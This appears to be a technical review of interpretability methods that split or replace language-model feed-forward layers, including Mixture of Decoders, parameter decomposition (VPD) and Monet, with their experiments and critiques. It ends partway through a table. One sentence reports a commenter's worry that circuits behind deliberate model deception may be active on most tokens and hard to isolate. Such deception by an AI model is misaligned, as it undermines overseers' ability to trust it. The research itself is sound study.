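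One of the paper's experiments suggests that the dense part matters a great deal. In Llama, a hidden layer with the same gated form as the original gave almost ten times less error than one with plain ReLU or GELU neurons, although the experts worked the same way in each version. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the experts divide the layer's work in a meaningful way.

### Probing and steering

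Oldfield and colleagues used 24 yes-or-no tasks about whole texts to test whether the experts correspond to recognisable concepts. The tasks covered news topics, programming languages, review sentiment, European languages and the professions of people in short biographies. For each task, they chose the 100 experts whose average scores differed most between the two classes, trained a simple classifier on each expert's score alone, and reported the best result.

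The best experts were competitive with the best transcoder features but not better overall. On ten further tasks, which involved predicting whether a person was alive, or other facts about them, from the tokens of their surname, the experts did slightly worse on average. The classifiers used the router's scores before TopK, so they tested what the router can detect in the input but not the multipliers, which determine what an expert does.

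The steering test did involve the multipliers. For each of the first 100 experts in each layer, Oldfield and colleagues added 100 times the expert's output, Wₙᵀz, to the layer's output while the model continued the words "Let's talk about". For a transcoder, they added 100 times the feature's fixed vector. They generated ten texts per expert or feature. Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, rated each set of ten from 0 to 1 on how clearly the texts shared a theme or style, and on fluency.

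Again, the Mixture of Decoders was competitive with the other methods and showed a similar trade-off between a clear theme and fluent text. Oldfield and colleagues wanted to check that the experts affect the output predictably, and they say explicitly that they do not present the Mixture of Decoders as a leading steering method.

The test supports only part of that. The judges looked for any shared theme and did not check whether it matched the text that normally activates the expert, so an expert that responds to months could score well by making the model write about football. The comparison is also rough because both methods were tested at the same strength of 100, even though the length of an expert's output vector varies from token to token.

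### How separate the experts are

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, each expert has its own weights. In a Mixture of Decoders, the experts share the output Dᵀz, and each expert is a vector of scaling factors, one per output coordinate. The layer adds up the vectors of the active experts and multiplies each coordinate of Dᵀz by the corresponding total. The points below about reading and deleting experts follow from the formula, not from experiments.

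An expert has no fixed output to describe. In the worked example, expert 2 contributed (0.75, 2) when z was (1, 2). If z is (3, 0) instead, the shared output is (3, 0), and the same expert at the same strength contributes (0.75, 0). No expert can write to the second coordinate on that token, because every multiplier there acts on zero. One could list the texts on which an expert is active, as with a transcoder feature, but the expert's effect also depends on z and D, which the method leaves unexplained. The multipliers are not easy to interpret either, because they act on output coordinates rather than neurons.

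The experts also all receive the same vector, Dᵀz, which has 768 entries in GPT-2, compared with 3,072 in z. If D discards a distinction between two inputs, no expert can recover it, although the router can still send the two inputs to different experts.

Each expert's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so deleting an expert by setting its term to zero leaves every other expert's contribution in the layer unchanged. This is no longer true if one removes the expert from the router's list, because TopK then selects the expert with the next highest score. But deleting an expert removes very little of the layer. In the Llama layer, each expert has 6,144 parameters of its own, half multipliers and half router weights, while all the experts share about 75 million parameters in D and the hidden layer. Deleting an expert that is active only on French text would leave everything that training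 on French had put into those shared weights, and the other experts active on French text would still use it.

Training also tends to produce an expert that is active on every token. Oldfield and colleagues call it a shared expert and suggest that it performs a common base transformation, which frees the other K − 1 active experts to specialise. It doesn't fit the usual idea of an expert, which is used on only some inputs, and deleting it would presumably affect everything the model does.

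The always-active expert largely disappeared in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M when K was picked at random between 16 and 48 each time during training, instead of always being 32. Reconstruction error changed little. The matrix D is shared whether K is fixed or random.

### The forerunner: experts built from shared parts

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), by several of the same researchers, describes an earlier layer that also has experts with shared weights. Its main version writes all the expert matrices together in terms of R components. Each component r has a vector pᵣ that reads from the input and a vector qᵣ that writes to the output, and expert n has a strength sₙᵣ for each component:

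y = Σᵣ (pᵣ · x) (Σₙ aₙsₙᵣ) qᵣ

With inputs of width I and outputs of width O, this takes R × (N + I + O) parameters instead of N × I × O. A second version arranges the shared parts in a ring of small three-dimensional arrays, which can save more when there are very many experts. Both versions replace TopK with a smoother function that can still give many experts a weight of zero, which avoids abrupt switches between experts during training.

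The Mixture of Decoders is a special case of this formula, with z as the input, one component for each output coordinate, and each qᵣ fixed to write to a single coordinate. Its advantage is that the rank of its experts is guaranteed. An expert in the older layer can have a rank of at most R, which must be small to save parameters. Oldfield and colleagues tested this older layer as a replacement for trained layers, with 32 active experts and a fixed number of parameters. The older design did well when R was close to the output width and clearly worse when R was small, though still better than transcoders.

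The 2024 paper includes a deletion test, which the later one lacks. The researchers put the layer into image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set one expert's matrix to zero at a time and measured how accuracy changed in each class. Removing an ideal expert would reduce accuracy to zero in one class and leave the other 999 unchanged. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the experts came steadily closer to this ideal on average. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. The average excludes experts whose removal alone did not change accuracy in any class.

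This result is evidence that experts can have fairly separate effects even when they share most of their weights. But the layer was at or near the end of the network, where its output goes almost directly into the classification. When an expert is deleted from the middle of a language model, many later layers could compensate for the loss or spread the damage.

The paper also shows how the router's choices can help correct a biased model. An image model with 128 experts judged age correctly for only 55.5% of the women labelled as old. The researchers averaged the weights the router gave each expert on images of these women, then adjusted the model's age score whenever an image used a similar combination of experts. They left the experts' own parameters unchanged. Accuracy for the group rose to 86.6%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 89.0% to 84.7%. The same method raised hair-colour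 accuracy for blond men from 40.9% to 84.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only one point.

For language, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch with 256 experts in every feed-forward block. Its validation loss was 2.893 with the main version and 2.886 with the ring version, compared with 2.876 for an ordinary model of the same size. Separate matrices for 256 experts would have needed 14.5 billion feed-forward parameters, while the main version used 57 million. One expert in layer 5 was most active on compound adjectives and another on equality and comparison signs in code. These examples were selected, and the researchers note that they have no quantitative measure of specialisation for large models.

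### Transforms that share no weights

Researchers at Anthropic developed a similar method at about the same time but gave each linear map its own weights. In Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, the replacement layer is

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The vector eₜ and the threshold bₜ decide whether transform t is active and how strongly. Vₜ compresses the input into a smaller number of dimensions, called the transform's rank, and Uₜ expands the result to the output width. Keeping the rank low keeps the parameter count manageable. For every transform of rank 512, the best mix had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32.

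The researchers suspected that transcoders break computations into too many pieces, for example by learning a separate feature for each entry of an addition table. A transform could in principle represent the general operation directly.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, transforms had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest transform runs did better than transcoder runs with 1,024 times as much computing power. As with the Mixture of Decoders, comparing methods by their number of active units favors those with larger units. One active transform of rank 512 can write in 512 dimensions, while a transcoder feature writes in one, so ten active transforms may leave far more to explain than ten active transcoder features.

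The text that activates a transform is about as easy to describe as the text that activates a transcoder feature. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. To learn what the transforms do, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and looked for pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, but they found the results difficult to interpret.

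Tracing the transforms on particular prompts worked better. Some performed computations the researchers could interpret, but others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried information from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Many connections ran through transforms that respond to words like "is" or "Assistant", and the role of these transforms was unclear.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank encourages experts to take on narrower, more readable roles than the full-rank experts in the Mixture of Decoders, but they had not compared the two methods directly. Independent weights have a clear advantage for deletion, because removing a transform removes everything the replacement layer stored in Uₜ and Vₜ, which no other transform uses.

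### What a low error does and doesn't establish

Lindsey and colleagues also measured whether a replacement responds to small changes in its input the way the original layer does, a comparison that Olah had suggested for transcoders. They computed the Jacobian of the original layer and of its replacement, a table of how strongly each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate, and then took the cosine similarity between the two tables. In an 18-layer research model, transforms scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also seemed to score worse than smaller ones.

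Part of the reason is that a transcoder with K active features has a Jacobian of rank at most K, so it can respond to changes in at most K input directions. A few active transforms can respond to changes in hundreds. The Mixture of Decoders also avoids this limit, but Oldfield and colleagues tested its outputs, not its response to small input changes.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the same measure to open models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was only about 0.3. The features that closely matched a single original neuron in both what they read and what they wrote scored about as well on their own as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

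The same paper shows that reconstruction error can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active original neurons on each token and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's than a transcoder did, despite a substantially higher reconstruction error. Some of what a transcoder reproduces evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

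Their work also raises a doubt about classifier tests like those Oldfield and colleagues used. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best single neurons separated text with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. Yet the text that activated those neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A unit can therefore do well on a classification task without representing the concept.

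### Why a dense layer might split into small linear experts

It is not obvious that a layer trained to use all its neurons should be well approximated by a few experts at a time. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, argues that the explanation lies in the layer's inputs. Suppose every input x is a combination of at most k vectors from a large list, and that the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on in this list have length 1 and are almost at right angles to each other. Then x is close to the sum of its components along the vectors it contains:

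x ≈ Σᵢ (vᵢ · x) vᵢ

For any matrix A, it follows that

Ax ≈ Σᵢ (vᵢ · x) Avᵢ

Each term multiplies one output vector by the component of x along one direction, so a single linear neuron can compute it. If a router activates only the k neurons for the vectors present in x, their combined output closely approximates that of the whole linear map. The error shrinks as the vectors get closer to being at right angles to each other. Boix-Adsera extends the argument to some nonlinear functions, using experts with more than one neuron.

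The structure of the inputs is essential. Boix-Adsera proves that if the inputs are random noise, equally likely to point in any direction, such a mixture generally can't closely approximate even the function that returns its input unchanged. To do so, it would have to activate at least half as many neurons as the input has dimensions or have an enormous number of possible expert combinations.

Experiments on the middle layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M are consistent with this. Boix-Adsera trained mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts to imitate each layer, and also trained small dense layers with the same number of active neurons. On the models' activations from Wikipedia text, the mixtures captured more of the original layer's output than the dense layers did. In Pythia-410M, the mixtures had no significant advantage on random inputs with the same mean and covariance as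 those activations.

The theorem proves only that a mixture exists in which each expert corresponds to one direction that the model uses. Such experts would be ideal units for interpretation, but a trained mixture could have a low error and still divide up the inputs in some other way, as the transcoder did in the small model with known units.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) trains language models from the start with experts of nearly the same form. Each expert reads one direction and writes one vector, with no nonlinearity of its own. The router activates eight experts at a time in each of several parallel channels. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters.

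These models predicted text better than dense models trained with the same amount of computation and were competitive with two other mixture-of-experts designs. Adding a nonlinear function to the experts made the results worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. This fits what Korznikov and colleagues found when they trained models with few active neurons from the start. However, Schug's largest training runs were small compared with those of commercial models.

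Schug looked at what the experts do in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens that used similar sets of experts were often related in meaning. For instance, the closest matches for "dog" in other stories included other animals. Characters' names also used similar sets of experts. For less predictable words such as "wore", the closest matches had no apparent connection.

Schug then tested how the experts affect predictions of simple facts. While the model processed a sentence like "The turtle was", Schug replaced the selected experts with those selected for a different noun. This moved the prediction moderately toward the other noun's adjective. The effect was stronger at the noun than at "was", and much stronger when the swap covered all four layers than when it covered any single one.

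## Splitting the weight matrices into rank-one parts

Transcoders and the Mixture of Decoders are new layers that approximate an existing one, so editing one of their units changes only the approximation. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the originals, so rescaling, rewriting or subtracting a part edits the model itself.

The parts are usually rank-one matrices, each the product UVᵀ of two vectors. For an input x, such a part computes the number V · x and outputs U scaled by it. An ordinary feed-forward layer has two matrices to split: the up-projection, which feeds the neurons, and the down-projection, which produces the layer's output.

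The original neurons already split the down-projection this way, with one part for each value vᵢ. Parameter decomposition can also use parts that read and write in any other direction. It can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for concepts in superposition.

As with groups of neurons, the fact that the parts add up exactly to the original matrix is little evidence that the model uses them as units. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one part that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, but it can also be split along any other pair of perpendicular directions. The methods therefore need a further test of which parts the model uses as units, and they differ mainly in that test.

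### From whole-network parts to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for the set of parts that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input, averaged over the training data. Each part has a value for every parameter in the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, runs the network with only the K most important parts, and trains those parts to reproduce the original network's output.

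*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three faults in APD. Every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on K, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. And gradients often predict the effect of removing a part poorly.

SPD splits each matrix into rank-one parts, which are much smaller than APD's parts. It replaces APD's gradient estimates and fixed K with a learned prediction of which parts the network doesn't need for a given input, and it checks the prediction by weakening those parts by random amounts. SPD found the known mechanisms in every toy network it was tested on, including two that APD could barely handle.

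In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed 96 parts. Three parts in the first feed-forward layer were each active on only one of the sentences, two on pieces of Bryant's name and one on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. The edited model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

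Two sentences are little data for a decomposition. Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to those sentences, and training can use the leftover parts to build a smaller circuit that the original model never had. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the matrices at a time during training.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They found that random weakening is too lenient a test for language models. When they trained with random weakening alone, a deliberate search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the predictions worse than random. Some parts also did two unrelated jobs, one when V · x was positive and another when negative. VPD adds an adversary for the first problem and a new penalty for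 the second.

### Causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, summed over the parts c

The remainder Δ is whatever the parts fail to capture. At every token position, each part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the part would change the model's predictions, and 0 means that it can be weakened or removed freely. VPD tests these values by running the model with altered matrices

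W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + r_Δ Δ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

The test can set each r to any number from 0 to 1. A part's strength can then range from its importance up to 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one with importance 0.5 can have any strength from 0.5 to 1, and one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as unimportant, which stops the method from leaving useful computation there.

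A separate neural network predicts the importances. It reads the inputs to all the matrices at once, at every position in the text, including later positions. The layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they took apart. Although the parts are simple, the rule for when each one matters is complex, and nobody has interpreted it.

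### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose on some input part A writes (5, 0) and part B writes (−5, 0). Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes all the unimportant parts together could give both an importance of 0. But removing A alone shifts the output by 5. Someone who deleted A to change the model's behaviour elsewhere would also damage it on this input, where the test had given A an importance of 0. VPD tests the combinations between removing neither part and removing both, so it has to mark both as important.

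The weaker test would also accept a decomposition unrelated to the model. Each training text could have its own part, built to produce the right output on that text and given importance 1 there and 0 on all others. The remainder could absorb the difference so that everything still added up to the original weights. This lookup table would produce the right output on every training text with all the unimportant parts off, but turning some of them on would ruin the output because the parts for other texts would interfere.

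For the same reason, explanations of different inputs should combine. If one set of parts explains the model's answer on one text and another set explains its answer on a second text, a model with both sets should still give both answers.

Trying every combination is impossible, so VPD samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the worst ones. An unlimited search would be too strict a test. If 100 idle circuits each add 1 or −1 of noise to some output, their sum is typically around 10, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would raise it to about 50. To keep the adversary from exploiting such noise, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate decompositions with an adversary that must use the same values of r for every text in a batch.

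### The five loss terms

Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together to minimise

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero if they match. f(x, W) stands for the model's predictions on text x with weights W.

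| Term | What it penalises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Changed predictions under the worst strengths the adversary finds | max over r of D(f(x, W), f(x, W′)) |
| Random | Changed predictions under random strengths | D(f(x, W), f(x, W′)), r random |
| Importance | Needing many parts at a position | Σ gᵖ, averaged over positions |
| Frequency | Needing the same part at many positions | Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), divided by the number of positions |
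| Remainder | Weights that the parts don't capture | Average squared entry of Δ |

In the frequency term, s_c is the sum of gᵖ for part c over all positions in the batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the parts in use.

The frequency term favors splitting a part that does two jobs. A part that is fully important at four positions adds 4 × log₂ 5, or about 9.3, before the division. Two parts that share those positions, each fully important at two of them, add a total of 2 × 2 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3. The importance term is the same in both cases, so it would not favor the split on its own.

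### A four-layer model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. They split all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They started with 38,912 parts, about two-thirds of them in the feed-forward matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model used about 205 parts per token position on average.

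The model's second layer has 3,072 neurons but only 462 living parts across its two feed-forward matrices. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so if the trained matrices have close to that rank, 462 rank-one parts can't add up to both. In that case, the rest of the weights must be in dead parts or in the remainder. The exact sum that motivates the method includes these leftover weights, which have no labels or descriptions.

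The next table shows how well the parts predict text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts that run | Next-token loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
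| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 looks small, but it takes the model back to where it was after about an eighth of its training. The 205 parts therefore account for the broad outline of its predictions and miss much of what it learned later. (The loss is lower with random strengths because many of the unimportant parts are still partly on.)

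The adversary's search for harmful removals does far more damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so the 160-step search found removals that make the predictions much worse than uniform ones. All the removals involve only parts, or portions of parts, that VPD had marked as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search, but they suspect a better one could withstand much more than this.

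### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four feed-forward layers at once, either with VPD's important parts or with transcoders, and measured how much the loss rose. At a given sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer or active parameters.

The transcoders, however, had learned to copy each layer's output, while VPD had trained on the model's final predictions, which is what the test measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer did better. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features per layer, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. VPD also trained on far more text, about 13 billion tokens according to the listed settings, against 500 million for the transcoders.

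But those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations, and when they instead received the other transcoders' imperfect outputs, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Others were trained on the imperfect outputs, and the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes. VPD's results barely changed between conditions. Ordinary transcoders were about as easy to interpret as VPD's parts, but transcoders trained on final predictions were harder.

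VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of parts, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, by the count in that test. Transcoders used nearly all the features they had. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a larger one, while 2.7% of the parts in the smallest VPD run had more than one in the largest run. The comparison of matches overstates VPD's advantage, because its parts often have no close match at all in another run.

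The decomposition is similarly unstable when repeated with a different random seed. When each vector was matched with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors that parts write and 0.52 for those they read. For whole rank-one parts, it was 0.28. For the vectors that transcoder features write, it was 0.81 with ordinary transcoders and 0.44 with transcoders trained on final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, people can reliably edit the model through a part even if that part isn't one of the model's natural units.

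### Labelling and clustering the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the 10,000 most active parts. For each part, they gave Gemini up to 30 passages in which the part was important, each with about 20 tokens of context on either side. They also gave it the tokens the part tends to respond to and the tokens the language model tends to predict there. Gemini then wrote a label of about eight words.

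They tested readability separately by showing a language model several passages, all but one of which activated the same part, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features when passages with an importance below 0.1 weren't counted. Some parts are still mixed. For example, one in the first layer's down-projection is important on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, many of them scientific.

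A single computation often needs several parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster them. It looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of parts in it. The first term is the number of bits needed to name the group each time it appears, and the second is the number needed to describe its contents. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two single parts are each important at 10 positions. Keeping the parts separate takes 200 + 20α bits. Merging them takes about 100 + 20α bits if the positions are the same, but about 200 + 40α if they never coincide.

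The algorithm starts with each part in its own group and merges one pair of groups at a time, usually choosing among the few merges that give the lowest value of its objective. It keeps the grouping reached when further merges stop lowering that value. It only detects parts that are important at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the clusters because most parts were readable individually.

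### Tracing and removing feed-forward parts

On the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. Two down-projection parts, one in the third layer and one in the fourth, contribute most to this prediction. Removing either one from the original model lowered the probability, to 0.243 for one and 0.158 for the other, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as ")", which fits the parts' apparent role in singling out angle brackets.

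Another example shows that a small set of parts can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Searching without an adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raised this to 0.895 on their own. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and two in the third feed-forward layer respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But under adversarial removal of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

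Even a complete list of parts wouldn't explain how a feed-forward layer computes its output. VPD splits the matrices on either side of the neurons, but the nonlinear function still acts on each neuron, which can receive input from many up-projection parts at once. The arrows in these traces summarise how strongly one part affects another on a particular text, but they don't give the rule that connects them. A rough first measurement suggests that most strong interactions occur within clusters or involve a few parts that interact with nearly all the others.

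### Rewriting the emoticon part

Bushnaq and colleagues tested control over the model by editing it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Because ":", ";" and "=" have many other uses, the edit has to act only where the model has detected the start of an emoticon.

They found six parts in the third layer's down-projection that are active on the first character of emoticons and almost nowhere else, even on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of them. They left its read vector V alone and replaced its write vector U with a vector along the direction u that raises the model's score for the token "o". With u scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

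W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old part, and subtracting αuVᵀ puts the new one in its place. The new part has a minus sign because V · x is negative when this part is active, so the two negatives cancel and the score for "o" goes up. The number α sets the strength of the edit and is 3 in the paper's examples.

The edit worked without any training. A larger α made "o" more likely but caused more side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the side effects as the divergence between the edited model's predictions and the original's, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text from the whole dataset where the part was not important.

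They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank change to a matrix. They applied LoRA to the same down-projection and trained it to predict "o" after an emoticon's first character without changing the surrounding predictions. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both. Goodfire, the interpretability company where half of the researchers work, also acknowledges a performance gap in its *Paper Summary* (2026).

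Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal with nothing else. The edit also replaced the write vector entirely, so its success shows that V detects emoticons but not whether U had a meaningful role. They did not compare the edit with rewriting the output of a single original neuron, which would need no decomposition.

A later experiment on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* (August 2026), rescaled parts to destroy the model's ability to predict German. The first attempt used 16 parts, nine of them in feed-forward matrices, and often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the parts had labels that referred to foreign languages in general. Only one, in an attention matrix, had a label that mentioned German alone. Rescaling just that part reduced German prediction to chance after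 about four German training tokens, with little damage to English, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, even though nothing in the training protected them. Italian still got worse, and the part's activating examples suggested that its label was too narrow in mentioning only German.

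### Scaling to larger models

All of the VPD results above come from one small four-layer model, and many of its abilities are as simple as closing brackets. The May 2026 announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about, but applying it requires careful tuning of the penalties and learning rates, and the importance network probably has to grow with the model.

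VPD did badly in the one test on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied several methods to one matrix in each of three models. In a down-projection of Gemma-2-2B, a language model could pick out the passage that didn't belong for VPD's parts only 20% of the time, the rate for random guessing. Pairs of VPD parts were also active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44. Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, reached 62% and an overlap of 0.03. VPD's creators might have been able to tune it to do better, since its results depend so much on the settings.

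Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. VPD trains each part based on its effect on the model's final predictions, and in a deep model that signal has to travel back through many layers. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly, and switches each one on with a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time. Adding the direct signal to VPD improved its parts, but they were still worse than ASPD's.

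But ASPD leaves out both the adversary and the requirement that the parts add up to the original matrix. Like a transcoder, it can reproduce the matrix's output with parts that the model doesn't contain. Cao and colleagues describe transcoders as a special case of their approach. ASPD works on larger models partly because it gives up the guarantee that made splitting the weights attractive.

Larger models may also use their weights in ways that suit VPD less well. VPD separates computations by finding inputs on which the model needs one but not another. A commenter on the announcement argued that the most important circuits, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are always in use, and had done so in an attention layer, but expected it to have trouble telling circuits apart if one layer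 contained many that were all active at every position.

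## Models trained with many small experts from the start

Splitting a layer after training leaves some doubt about whether the model itself uses the resulting units. A model can instead be designed so that its feed-forward computation has to pass through small, separable units from the first training step. Such a model needs no replacement layer, so there is no reconstruction error, and switching off a unit changes the model itself. However, training a model this way may make it worse at predicting text than an ordinary model of the same size, or it may need more computation to match one.

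### How Monet builds 262,144 experts

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts in every feed-forward layer. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons and the residual stream is 2,048 wide, so an expert has 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights. Storing every expert separately would take about 17.2 billion weights per layer.

Monet instead builds each expert from two halves. A layer stores 512 bottom halves Uᵢ, which map the input to 16 neurons, and 512 top halves Vⱼ, which map 16 neurons to the output. Any bottom half can join any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Leaving out bias terms, expert (i, j) computes

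E(i, j)(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

The number of stored weights therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Here it is 512 × 65,536, or about 33.6 million, the same number as in an ordinary feed-forward layer of this width.

The router gives each bottom half a weight aᵢ and each top half a weight bⱼ, most of them zero, and expert (i, j) gets the product aᵢbⱼ. The sum over all experts then simplifies to

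Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx) = Σⱼ bⱼVⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢ σ(Uᵢx))

so the layer never has to compute the experts one by one. But it still computes all 8,192 neurons for every token, so Monet doesn't save computation the way an ordinary mixture-of-experts model does. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more computation than a comparable dense model, and it would need 29% more if groups of four layers didn't share their routing weights.

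Using products also limits the router's choices. If it gives positive weights to bottom halves 1 and 2 and to top halves 1 and 2, all four combinations become active, so it can't activate only (1, 1) and (2, 2). Monet therefore runs several routers side by side, eight in this model, and adds their results. Two extra terms in the training loss favour even use of the halves across the text and a clear choice on each token. Unlike training methods that assign chosen data to chosen units, Monet doesn't set in advance what each expert learns.

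A second version of Monet divides each expert so that each half supplies half of the expert's neurons and writes to half of the output coordinates. This version did better on benchmarks. The table compares its average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent, with that of dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

| Dense model | Monet | No examples: dense | No examples: Monet | Five examples: dense | Five examples: Monet |
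|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M | 850M | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Monet loses between 0.6 and 1.7 points, despite having slightly more parameters.

Some of its experts look very specific. One fires on US states and another on chemical formulas. Two respond to the token "Bay", one in place names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". But one that Park and colleagues list under biology fires on "tort" in "tortoise", "tortilla" and "tortured", as well as on text about extinction. These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge having no quantitative measure of how readable the experts are.

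### Switching off subjects

The stronger evidence for Monet comes from switching off experts. Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability on that subject was at least twice as high as on any other, then switched off that subject's experts. They ran similar tests on a dense model and on OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the 14 subjects, in percentage points.

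| Model | What they removed | Target subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet 1.4B | 2.2% of experts on average | −2.7 | −0.2 |
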